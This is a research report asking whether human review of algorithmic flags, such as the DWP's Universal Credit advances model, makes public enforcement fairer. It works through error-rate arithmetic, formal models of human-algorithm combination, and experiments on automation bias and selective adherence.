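# Does Human Review of Algorithmic Recommendations Keep Public Enforcement Fair?

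## What is being combined, and what fairness means here

Public enforcement is the checking, investigating, penalising or detaining of people by a state body under the law. Many public agencies use algorithms to help choose whom to target for these actions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using it to choose which facilities to inspect. The algorithm may be a fixed rule or a model fitted to past cases. It produces an algorithmic recommendation, which is a score, flag, match or suggested action that goes to an official. In human review, the official examines the recommendation and can accept or reject it before the agency acts. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, whether it is harsher or more lenient.

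The legal scholar Michael Karanicolas (2024) doubted that officials are the safeguard agencies usually present them as, because human review "is not always meaningful". He wrote his study, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, for the US body that advises federal agencies on procedure. Whether human review makes enforcement fairer depends on what the algorithm gets wrong, what officials get wrong, and what happens when one works from the other's output.

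### One request for money

A new claimant of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP used to require every claimant to attend an interview first. Now, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the system, a machine-learning model uses the claim data to calculate a score when the request comes in, which is the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score puts the request in the high-risk class, the request is flagged, meaning it goes to a DWP employee.

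The employee looks at the available information and approves or declines the request, which is the first point at which a person can change the result. A claimant whose request fails can appeal or ask again, and their Universal Credit claim continues separately. A claimant whose flagged request succeeds typically gets the money a day later than someone no fraud control picked out. DWP told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that its staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million.

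The flag does not by itself open an investigation, which is a further step. In October 2026 a minister said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that helps select claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions.

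Other people decide on penalties. If the department prosecutes for fraud, a court decides. *Variation in the Universal Credit sanction rate between jobcentres* (DWP Conditionality and Sanctions Analysis Team, 2025) describes a separate process for breaches of the benefit's conditions, such as failing to carry out required work-related activities. A decision maker considers whether the claimant had a good reason and, if not, cuts the payment. The claimant can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. At each of these points someone can reverse the outcome, but only in cases that have come through the earlier stages.

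Involving an official also changes the claimant's legal position. UK law gives people specific rights over significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

### Inconsistency and group disparity

Inconsistency, or noise, means that similar cases are treated differently because they reached different officials, or the same official at different times. Group disparity means a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups, such as races, sexes or nationalities. An agency can have either without the other.

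In an office with two officials, one might refuse 10% of requests and the other 50%, regardless of who is asking. If files are assigned at random, every nationality has a 30% refusal rate, but each claimant's outcome still depends on which official gets the file. Replacing both officials with a rule that refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year would ensure that like files get like answers, but recent immigrants may bear most of the refusals. If instead one official is hard on foreigners and the other is equally hard on natives, their prejudices cancel out in the totals, and the office shows no group disparity even though both officials discriminate.

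The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, Sibony and Sunstein, popularized the distinction between bias and noise with the example of a shooting range. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book *Noise* (2021), a biased team's shots land close together but off target, while a noisy team's shots scatter. In *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?*, a review of the book, the economist Arnold Kling quotes its claim that such scatter "can create rampant injustice" and finds the case for treating noise as a source of unfairness convincing.

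In a 2023 interview, *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Cass Sunstein compares disability benefits to a lottery if different judges would decide the same case differently. Some judges are stricter overall. Others differ by type of claim, so one doubts claims of depression but readily accepts claims of chronic pain, while a colleague does the reverse. The same judge may also be harsher when tired.

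At least in US disability appeals, the outcome does depend partly on which judge hears the case. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a study by Congress's auditors at the GAO, estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. The auditors held constant various features of claimants, judges and hearing offices, which makes this much better evidence than a raw comparison. British sanction rates offer only a raw comparison. In the summer of 2024 over 80% of jobcentres had rates between 4% and 8%, but, as the DWP analysts point out, a jobcentre whose claimants miss more appointments will sanction more of them even if its staff apply the rules exactly as everyone else does.

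A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, unlike officials, who differ in strictness and have bad days. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors by eliminating noise, and that they can also counteract cognitive biases because they do not use mental shortcuts. The algorithm need not be sophisticated. Jason Collins, summarising an earlier article by Kahneman and colleagues, describes how they measured noise at two financial firms as the typical gap between two employees' judgments of the same case, expressed as a percentage of the average judgment. Noise averaged 48% at one firm and 60% at the other, and experience did not appear to reduce it. The article's remedy was a simple scoring rule with six to eight variables.

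This argument is strongest on noise. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if either its inputs or the outcome it predicts reflects past discrimination. The second could happen with the advances model. Its developers fitted it to the outcomes of past requests, and if those outcomes include officials' unfair refusals, the model will learn to reproduce them. Consistency is also limited, because the department retrains the model from time to time and the same request could get a different score next year.

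The argument has another gap that matters more here. Sunstein distinguishes algorithms that advise from algorithms that decide. The guarantee of identical answers covers the decision only if the algorithm makes it. If the algorithm only advises, the guarantee covers the flag, and the claimant's outcome still depends on which official handles the file.

### Three ways to count a wrong flag

The measured gap in errors between groups depends on the denominator. The false positive rate is the share of a group's innocent members whom the algorithm flags. The false positive share is the share of all the group's members whom it flags wrongly. The false discovery rate is the share of the group's flagged members who are innocent. The invented groups below differ in how many of their members broke the rules, and the algorithm catches half of the rule-breakers in each.

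| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Broke the rules | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, correctly | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged, wrongly | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 800 = 12.5% | 50 of 900 = 5.6% |
| False positive share | 100 of 1,000 = 10% | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| False discovery rate | 100 of 200 = 50% | 50 of 100 = 50% |

Half the flags in each group are wrong, so an official has no reason to trust a flag less for one group than for the other. But an innocent member of Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of Group B. If the agency could withdraw 56 of A's wrong flags, the two false positive rates would be equal, but A's false discovery rate would drop to 44 in 144, or 31%, against 50% for B. The agency would then be acting on much weaker evidence against members of B than against members of A.

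The conflict is arithmetical. Write *b* for the share of a group who broke the rules, *t* for the share of those whom the algorithm catches, and *d* for the false discovery rate. Then

false positive rate = *t* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If *t* and *d* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the algorithm makes no wrong flags. Catching a smaller share of rule-breakers in the group that has more of them could make these rates equal, but it would create another disparity.

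The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending by criminal defendants in the United States. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) recounts ProPublica's finding that the tool's false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice that for White defendants. But COMPAS is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to about the same rate of reoffending in either group, and calibration may be incompatible with equal error rates. Narayanan considers the dispute too narrow, because detaining people for crimes they might commit could be unjust even if the error rates were equal.

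The advances model has a similar split. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Officials then declined the flagged requests at almost the same rate for both groups (a ratio of 0.97, which was not statistically significant). If the officials' decisions were correct, the false discovery rates are about equal. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often with about the same accuracy, it also wrongly flagged more than twice as many of them per head, so their false positive share is at least 2.27 times as high. The department judged concerns of discrimination to be minimal and said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities.

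Leaving nationality out of the inputs does not prevent this, because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality closely enough to produce a gap. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into the model, accepted the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in it, and took no further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

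### What a reviewer can change

How much human review can correct depends on which cases reach the reviewer. A judge who receives a risk score for every defendant can detain someone with a low score as well as release someone with a high one. DWP staff review the flagged requests and a random sample of those the model rated low risk. They can clear an honest claimant who was flagged, but they can catch a fraud the model missed only if it is in the sample, and they do not decide whose requests are reviewed.

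Suppose that reviewers clear half of the wrong flags in each group in the table. The false positive share falls from 10% to 5% in Group A and from 5% to 2.5% in Group B. This spares 75 people a wrongful penalty, but members of A are still twice as likely as members of B to suffer one. That ratio stays the same whenever reviewers clear the same share of wrong flags in both groups. To make the rates equal, they would have to clear a larger share in A than in B.

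Some officials choose among flagged cases because they do not have time to work through the whole list. An inspector with fifty flagged addresses and time for ten makes a different kind of decision from a caseworker who must answer every referral. Leaving an address unvisited does not necessarily mean the inspector disagrees with the algorithm about it. If the inspector prefers certain neighbourhoods, inspections can be lopsided even when the list is balanced.

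Two habits of reviewers matter throughout this report, and researchers have looked for both in controlled experiments. The first, automation bias, is following a recommendation even when other evidence available to the reviewer shows it is wrong. For example, an official declines a request because the system flagged it, even though the file proves the claimant's identity and address. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show automation bias, because the flags may be good. DWP tries to guard against it by withholding the score, not telling staff that the model generated the referral, and mixing in the low-risk sample. This should help, but staff may still guess that a request has reached them for a reason, because the department pays many others automatically.

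Selective adherence means that reviewers follow recommendations more readily when they fit what the reviewers already believe about a group. An official who thinks foreigners cheat might accept a flag on a foreign claimant at once, but search a British claimant's file for a reason to dismiss the same flag. The resulting decisions would be biased even if the algorithm's scores were not.

So review can have four results, and several can occur in the same office. Officials can reintroduce inconsistency by responding differently to the same flag. They can add their own bias by being harder on one group than the recommendations warrant. They can leave the algorithm's bias in place by approving every recommendation or, as in the example above, by reviewing everyone equally well. Or they can correct errors, most plausibly when they have information the model lacks, such as what the claimant said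 on the telephone.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs to compare the algorithm alone, officials alone, and the two together, on the same or comparable cases. If the gap between groups is wider with review than under the algorithm alone, the reviewers have added to it. If the gap is the same, they have left it unchanged. If errors fall and the gap narrows, they are correcting some of the algorithm's errors. The results for officials alone are needed to judge whether the combination improves on what the agency did before. Inconsistency needs a separate test, in which several officials get the same file. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, found the evidence unclear on whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than the human processes that preceded them. It held that the overall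 decision-making process is what should be judged.

The comparison also needs an independent way of knowing who broke the rules, and agencies often lack one. DWP counts a flag as correct when an official declines the request. By that measure, flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample, which suggests that the model picks out requests officials also judge to be wrong. The ratio cannot show whether the officials are right. If they wrongly refused more non-UK nationals, DWP would count the extra refusals as correct flags.

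## Formal models of a fair algorithm with a human reviewer

A formal model avoids the problem of not knowing who really broke the rules, because its author stipulates the facts, including how biased the algorithm and the officials are. The author then works out what decisions the two produce together. The result depends heavily on how the author assumes officials use a recommendation.

### One fixed weight

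Suppose an official settles somewhere between the algorithm's judgment and their own. If both rate the suspiciousness of a file from 0 to 100, then

final judgment = *w* × machine judgment + (1 − *w*) × human judgment,

where *w* is the weight on the machine. An official with a *w* of 0 ignores the algorithm, and one with a *w* of 1 copies it. The assumption has some support. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues showing that people often take a constant weighted average of an algorithm's recommendation and the judgment they would have made alone.

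The gap between groups follows the same formula:

final gap = *w* × machine gap + (1 − *w*) × human gap.

Suppose the algorithm rates a Group A file 42 and a similar Group B file 40, while officials working alone would rate them 58 and 50. The gap between the groups is 2 points for the algorithm and 8 for the officials. If the algorithm's weight, *w*, is 0.7, the final ratings are 46.8 and 43. The resulting gap of 3.8 is less than half the officials' gap but nearly twice the algorithm's. An agency that used to rely on officials alone therefore becomes fairer when it adds the algorithm, but would be fairer still if it used only the algorithm.

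Reviewers also become more consistent with one another, because only the human part of the rating varies from one official to the next. The spread between them is (1 − *w*) times their unaided spread. With *w* = 0.7, if the strictest official would have rated a file 10 points above the most lenient one, they now differ by 3.

With a fixed weight, the final gap lies between the algorithm's gap and the officials' gap, so the combined decision is never more biased than the worse of the two.

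### When the weight varies

Officials may give the algorithm different weights. Suppose two of them would each rate a file 60, and the algorithm rates it 40. One trusts the algorithm a lot (*w* = 0.9) and ends up at 42, while the other is sceptical (*w* = 0.5) and ends up at 50. They would have agreed without the algorithm, so the recommendation has created an inconsistency of 8 points.

Officials can also give the algorithm's score a different weight for each group, which is called selective adherence. In the example with gaps of 2 and 8, the algorithm scores both files as less suspicious than the officials do. Suppose the officials readily accept the lower score for Group B (*w* = 0.9) but mostly reject it for Group A (*w* = 0.3). The final ratings are then 53.2 for Group A and 41 for Group B. The gap is 12.2, well above the officials' own gap of 8. If they swap the weights, Group A's rating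 is 3.4 points lower than Group B's.

Making everyone use one weight would limit what reviewers can add. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that with a constant weight the combination can never have a lower average error than both the human and the algorithm. To beat both, reviewers must rely more on the algorithm where it is better and more on themselves where they are better. In one of the paper's examples, with two equally common kinds of case, humans have an average error of 1.15 on the first kind and 0.35 on the second, and the algorithm has 0.2 and 0.8. Reviewers who put three quarters of the weight on whichever is better get 0.44 and 0.46. Their overall error of 0.45 is lower than the algorithm's 0.5 and the humans' 0.75, and the difference between the two kinds of case almost disappears. If they put three quarters of the weight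 on whichever is worse, their overall error is 0.80, higher than that of either alone.

Even in the good outcome, the error on the second kind of case rose from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues showed that whenever the combination is more accurate than humans or the algorithm alone, at least one kind of case does no better than it did with only humans. If the kinds of case correspond to race or nationality, at least one group gets no benefit. The gap in error between groups can also be larger for the combination than for either alone. In another of their examples, the gap is 0.80 for the humans, 0.83 for the algorithm and about 0.84 for the combination, even though the combination is the most accurate of the three. They found that this cannot happen when, of the two groups with the highest and lowest combined error, humans do better on one and the algorithm does better on the other.

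These proofs assume that on each kind of case the combined error lies between the human's and the algorithm's, which excludes mistakes that cancel out. If a file deserves a 50 and the algorithm rates it 40 while the official rates it 60, their average is exactly right. So the result on constant weights is probably too pessimistic for offices where officials and the algorithm err in opposite directions.

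### Clearing wrong flags

Where officials clear or uphold flags instead of adjusting a score, what matters is how many wrong flags there are and what share of them reviewers clear. Here are three cases with two groups of equal size:

| Wrong flags (A, B) | Share cleared (A, B) | Wrongly investigated (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 50%, 30% | 30, 42 |
| 60, 60 | 40%, 40% | 36, 36 |
| 60, 120 | 50%, 75% | 30, 30 |

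In the top row, the algorithm treats the groups equally and the reviewers create the whole disparity. The middle row has no disparity between the groups. But suppose the 40% is an average of two reviewers who each get half the files, one clearing 20% of wrong flags and the other 60%. A wrongly flagged person then has an 80% chance of being investigated by the strict reviewer's decision and a 40% chance by the lenient one's, depending on who gets the file. The office wrongly investigates 72 people in both rows, but a wrongly flagged person's chance of being investigated depends on their group in the top row and on their reviewer in the middle row.

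In the bottom row, the algorithm wrongly flags twice as many people in Group B, and the reviewers fully correct this by clearing the two groups at very different rates. Unequal clearing rates are therefore not in themselves a sign of bias. But full correction is demanding, because if Group B has *r* times as many wrong flags, reviewers who clear a share *c* of those in Group A must clear 1 − (1 − *c*)/*r* of those in Group B. If wrong flags in DWP's advances model were as uneven as its flags overall (a ratio of 2.27), officials who cleared half of them for UK nationals would have to clear 78% for non-UK nationals. That could happen if the model's mistakes about non-UK nationals were easy to spot, for example because a recent visa explains a short address history.

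Reviewers of flagged cases can only take people off the list. Suppose each group has 100 people who broke the rules, and the algorithm flags 80 of them in Group A and 40 in Group B. Even perfect reviewers cannot catch more than 40 in Group B. They could equalise the groups only by knowingly letting off 40 guilty people in Group A. Otherwise a rule-breaker in Group A remains twice as likely to face a penalty for the same conduct.

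The agency may not notice, because it never learns the truth about the people it did not check. It could fill in the missing outcomes with a model's guesses, but then the gap it measures depends partly on how wrong those guesses are and how many it needs for each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves this and warns that a system tuned to reduce the measured gap may do so without reducing the real one. A random sample of unflagged cases, like DWP's, is a more direct remedy if it is large enough to compare groups.

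### Recommendations that officials follow selectively

An agency can estimate from past records how its officials decide on their own, but it cannot know which of an algorithm's recommendations they will follow until the algorithm is in use, by which time it may already be doing harm. Ge and colleagues therefore asked which algorithms would not make decisions less fair, whichever recommendations officials followed. In their model, cases come in types, such as first-time drug offenders in their forties, and people belong to one of two groups. For each combination of type and group, the official either adopts the recommendation or decides as before. Decisions are fair if people who deserve a favourable decision are equally likely to get one in both groups. An algorithm is "compliance-robustly fair" if no pattern of following and ignoring it makes the gap between the groups wider than it was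 with officials alone.

It is not enough for an algorithm to be fair in isolation. Suppose that officials alone grant leniency to 60% of deserving people in the advantaged group and 40% in the disadvantaged group. One algorithm would grant it to 70% of deserving people in both groups, and another would grant it to 50% in both.

| Whose recommendations officials follow | Gap with the 70% algorithm | Gap with the 50% algorithm |
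|---|---|---|
| Neither group's | 20 points | 20 points |
| Both groups' | 0 | 0 |
| Only the advantaged group's | 30 | 10 |
| Only the disadvantaged group's | 10 | 10 |

Both algorithms are perfectly fair on their own. The 70% algorithm, unlike the 50% one, lets officials be more generous to the group they already favour. If they are more generous only to that group, the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

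Ge and colleagues proved that an algorithm is safe in this sense exactly when it meets these conditions:

- Its own gap is no larger than the officials' gap.
- For every type of case, it is at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group as officials are.
- For every type of case, it is no more favourable to the advantaged group than officials are.

The result also holds if officials follow recommendations at random or take a weighted average of the recommendation and their own judgment, even when the weight varies by group, so it covers the selective adherence described above. If the estimate of officials' unaided decisions is off by up to 2 percentage points, the guarantee loosens by up to 8 points.

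An agency that insists on this guarantee has to reject the 70% algorithm, even though it would be better for deserving people in both groups if officials followed it. If officials are too harsh on everyone, a safe algorithm can recommend more leniency only for the disadvantaged group. If officials are already perfectly fair, the only safe algorithm reproduces their decisions and is therefore useless.

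Requiring an algorithm to be fair in isolation can also reduce accuracy. In one of the paper's proofs, most of one group deserves the favourable decision, most of the other does not, and the algorithm has no other information about anyone. If the deserving shares are 90% and 10%, an algorithm that is fair in isolation has to give both groups the same score, and its mean squared error is at least 0.25. The officials give the groups scores of 0.9 and 0.05, and their error is about 0.09. So no algorithm in this example is safe, fair in isolation and at least as accurate as the officials. The example is extreme, and the conflict disappears if the most accurate policy is already fair. But it shows that auditing an algorithm by itself for equal treatment can favour the wrong design.

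The authors then simulated different algorithms for 170 judges in Virginia, where courts introduced a risk tool in 2002 to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. They used earlier records to estimate each judge's unaided decisions and later ones to estimate their pattern of compliance with the tool. The most accurate algorithm made 54% of judges less fair, one designed to be fair in isolation made 14% less fair, and the robust design made only 2 of the 170 less fair, by a negligible amount. The simulation assumes that judges would treat a new tool as they treated the old one, but the theoretical guarantee does not require this.

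Another difficulty with the robust design is that it uses a separate algorithm for each judge. A design meant to limit group disparity could therefore give the same defendant different recommendations in different courtrooms. It also has to treat defendants differently by race.

### What officials infer from a score

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) examines whether an algorithm should know which group a person belongs to. If the agency applies the algorithm's predictions automatically, leaving out the group guarantees that two people who differ only in their group get the same result. The paper shows that when a human reviews the predictions, leaving out the group can make decisions less fair.

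In their model, the official wants to be accurate but starts with an exaggerated belief about how much the groups differ. The official can see which group each person belongs to and updates this belief rationally after seeing the prediction. The prediction is a simple average of past outcomes for similar people, calculated from unbiased data, either across both groups together or for each group separately.

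With separate averages, the expected gap in the official's decisions in their main example is again a weighted average:

final gap = *w* × true gap + (1 − *w*) × believed gap, where *w* = (*n*/2)τ² / (σ² + (*n*/2)τ²).

*n* is the number of past cases, half from each group, σ² is how much outcomes vary within a group, and τ² is how unsure the official is about each group's average. The weight on the truth, *w*, is higher when there is more data or the official is less confident. If the true gap is 2, the official believes it is 8 and *w* is 0.7, the final gap is 3.8, as before.

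With the pooled average, the final gap stays at 8 because the official treats the score as information about both groups together and moves both estimates by the same amount. In the simple weighted-average model, by contrast, a score with no gap reduces the officials' gap to 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The models differ in whether officials blend the score with their own opinion mechanically or think about what the score leaves out. If they think about what it leaves out, hiding nationality from the algorithm does nothing to counter the prejudice of an official who can see nationality in the file.

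The researchers also ran an experiment, and its preliminary results partly support their model. They asked 1,241 people to guess test-takers' maths scores, given each test-taker's age, gender and education and an average score for similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants guessed lower scores for women overall, although women had done better. When the average was specific to each gender, the overall gap in guesses was indistinguishable from zero. But the gender-specific averages made guesses differ more between men and women of the same age and education. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores for each gender, rather than thinking less of women with the same profile.

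For public enforcement, the assumption of unbiased data matters most. If the records reflect years of unfair refusals, separate averages will confirm officials' prejudice. If officials underestimate a real difference, learning its true size will widen the gap in their decisions.

Even an official with no false beliefs may undo an algorithm's fairness. Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, considered an algorithm with equal error rates across groups and an official who sees its output and the person's group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in Group A broke the rules, and 100 of 1,000 in Group B. The algorithm flags half of the rule-breakers in each group and 10% of everyone else. It therefore flags 180 people in Group A, of whom 100 (56%) broke the rules, and 140 in Group B, of whom 50 (36%) did. An official who investigates only people who are more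 likely than not to have broken the rules will investigate everyone flagged in Group A and nobody in Group B. As a result, 80 innocent people in Group A are investigated and none in Group B, even though the algorithm's false positive rate was the same for both groups.

Morgan and Pass proved that this tension is unavoidable unless the groups break the rules at nearly the same rate or the available information perfectly separates the guilty from the innocent. Otherwise, either the algorithm's errors are unequal between groups, or an official could have goals that are better served by treating the same score differently by group. An agency can forbid this, but it would then be asking officials to ignore information that would make their decisions more accurate.

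### Uncertain cases and long lists

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that withhold a prediction when it is too uncertain, leaving the official to decide alone. Predictions are often less certain for groups with little past data, so a larger share of their cases is decided without the algorithm, and differences between officials affect them more. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that reviewers differ by 10 points when unaided and by 3 with the algorithm. If the system withholds predictions for 10% of Group A and 30% of Group B, the average spread is 3.7 points for Group A and 5.1 for Group B. Outcomes in Group B then depend more on which official decides the case, even if the group's average outcome is no worse.

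The alternative is to show the uncertain prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues consider this legally safer in Britain, but they are unsure whether it improves decisions. A judge might accept an uncertain prediction of high risk despite the warning. They worry most that a judge will treat the warning as permission to override an uncertain prediction of low risk and impose a strict sentence. If judges do that more often to one group, the warning harms members of that group whom the algorithm rated low risk.

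Sending people a selected set of cases may also change how accurately they judge them. The earlier table and much of the theory assume that clearing rates are fixed. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first showed that common methods for passing hard cases to humans over-select rare categories. On a set of chest X-rays, methods set to pass on about 10% of all cases passed on between 38% and 48% of those in the rare category. They then had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies each. Participants whose images came overwhelmingly from one category were less accurate on that category than those who saw a balanced mix, probably because a long run of the same answer made them doubt it. If fraud reviewers behave similarly, and most of the flags they see are wrong, they might uphold some because they expected to find more fraud. Classifying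 galaxies is very different from judging benefit claims, so the study only gives a reason to doubt that clearing rates are fixed.

The disparity between groups also depends on how far down a ranked list an agency gets. Suppose two groups are the same size. The top risk category contains 30 people from Group A and 10 from Group B, and the next contains 100 from each. An agency that can inspect 240 people reaches 130 from Group A and 110 from Group B, a ratio of about 1.2. If budget cuts reduce its capacity to 40, the ratio rises to 3, though nobody has changed the algorithm or exercised any judgment. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) proves that under strict ranking such ratios can grow without limit as resources shrink. If each category instead gets a fixed share of the budget, the ratio stays the same until some category runs out of people.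 The paper models the distribution of help, such as housing, with no human reviewer, but the same arithmetic applies to inspections. A researcher who compares disparities before and after an agency introduces review therefore needs to check whether the agency's capacity changed at the same time.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models largely or entirely leave out the best argument for review, which is that an official can find out something new. In the model of Ge and colleagues, officials either accept the recommendation or fall back on their old habits. Donahue and colleagues assume that a person using a score cannot do better on a given kind of case than both the person alone and the score alone. But a caseworker who sees a flag, rings the claimant's landlord and clears the matter up does better than either the caseworker or the score would alone.

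The weighted average also produces a rating, while enforcement usually requires a yes-or-no decision. In the first example, the Group A claimant ended up with a rating of 46.8 and the Group B claimant with 43. If the agency refuses anything above 45, it refuses only the Group A claimant. If the cut-off is 50, it pays both and the gap has no effect. Gillis and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for yes-or-no decisions but have not proved it.

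The official in these models also wants only to be accurate. Real officials may dislike a group whatever the evidence, in which case better information will not help. They may also fear being blamed for clearing someone who later turns out to have committed fraud much more than being blamed for investigating someone honest.

Finally, most of the models cover only one round of decisions, so they leave out the effects of retraining the algorithm on reviewers' decisions. If the office that started with 60 wrong flags in each group retrains its algorithm after clearing 50% of them in Group A and 30% in Group B, the training data will label 30 honest people in Group A and 42 in Group B as cheats. The new algorithm may therefore be unfair even though the original was fair.

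## Controlled experiments with officials and lay people

Experiments can measure how much weight people give a recommendation and whether that weight depends on the person it concerns, which the formal models leave open. Researchers randomly assign the recommendation each participant sees, so a systematic difference in the decisions must come from the recommendation and not from the cases or the reviewers. But the experiments differ from real enforcement in that many participants are lay people working for a small bonus, and none can actually detain anyone or stop a payment.

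### Reviewers as a filter

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals limit discrimination by an AI system. The study asked 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to.

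The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had each added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had also each received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of the proceeds to return. The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would do well on these tasks. Unlike the "fair" models, the "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

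Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants, seeing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had performed better. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to see the fair system's grades and 477 to see the generic system's. They told professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

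The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone had favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the bias against men, while the generic system replaced it with a bias against women and also turned choices against Italians. The fair system did not reduce the bias by nationality. Participants had rated nationality as more important than gender before they started, so they may have held on to that preference more firmly.

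Neither system had much influence on any single choice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. But even a small weight on the system can reverse a small human bias. Suppose professionals favour women by 2 points, the system favours men by 20, and the weight on the system, *w*, is 0.2. The final gap is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4, so decisions favour men by 2.4 points.

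These reviewers reduced the influence of good and bad recommendations equally, so the fairness of the outcome depended on which system the researchers had given them. They did not simply copy the recommendations, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was too little trust in the algorithm rather than automation bias. Professionals who preferred men or Germans acted on that preference just as strongly with either system as without one.

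Hiring and lending differ from public enforcement in ways that could change these results. Participants had to favour one of two applicants, whereas an official can clear both suspects or pursue both. They earned money for picking strong performers, and most would have earned more by always following either system, including the discriminatory one. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An official with a legal duty to treat claimants equally might resist more, though one with a target for detecting fraud might not. Most importantly, participants could not get any information about an applicant that the system did not have. The study is therefore good evidence that professionals do not discount a system just because they know it discriminates, but much weaker evidence of how many wrong flags a caseworker would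 clear when able to read the file and make phone calls.

Reviewers might still be valuable if they caught the worst errors, whoever those errors affected. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether they do in an online experiment with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants predicted how American pupils ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers ensured that the two sources were about equally accurate. They randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

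The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentile points for people who could adjust the predictions and 17.4 for those who could not. Reviewers changed 60% of the quarter of recommendations with the largest errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. They also changed the recommendations with the largest errors by less, an average of 9.6 points compared with 11.3. They were as likely to change the model's recommendations as another person's, but they changed the model's by less, which suggests some automation bias. They also felt more confident in their predictions than the people who could not make adjustments.

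These differences are small, and the set-up probably explains part of them. Participants saw the same information about each pupil as the model did, so a profile that misleads the model, such as that of an ambitious pupil from a rich family who is bad at maths, will probably mislead them too. The experiment therefore casts most doubt on reviewers who see only what the algorithm saw. It measured accuracy, not group disparity, though the profiles stated each pupil's race.

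### Race, nationality and selective adherence

Much of the debate about biased use of algorithms goes back to an experiment from June 2018. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 25 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. All participants saw the defendants' race. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score from a model that used five facts about the defendant, such as age and previous arrests, but not race.

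The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew what each did next and could compare people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect forecaster would score 1. The false positive rate uses an estimated risk of 50% as the cut-off.

| | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
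| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants did better with the score than without it, but they would have done better still by copying it. The more confident participants were less accurate. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness had no detectable relation to how accurate and fair it had been on the cases they saw.

To see whether race mattered, Green and Chen calculated the score's influence for each defendant:

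influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) / (score − estimate without score).

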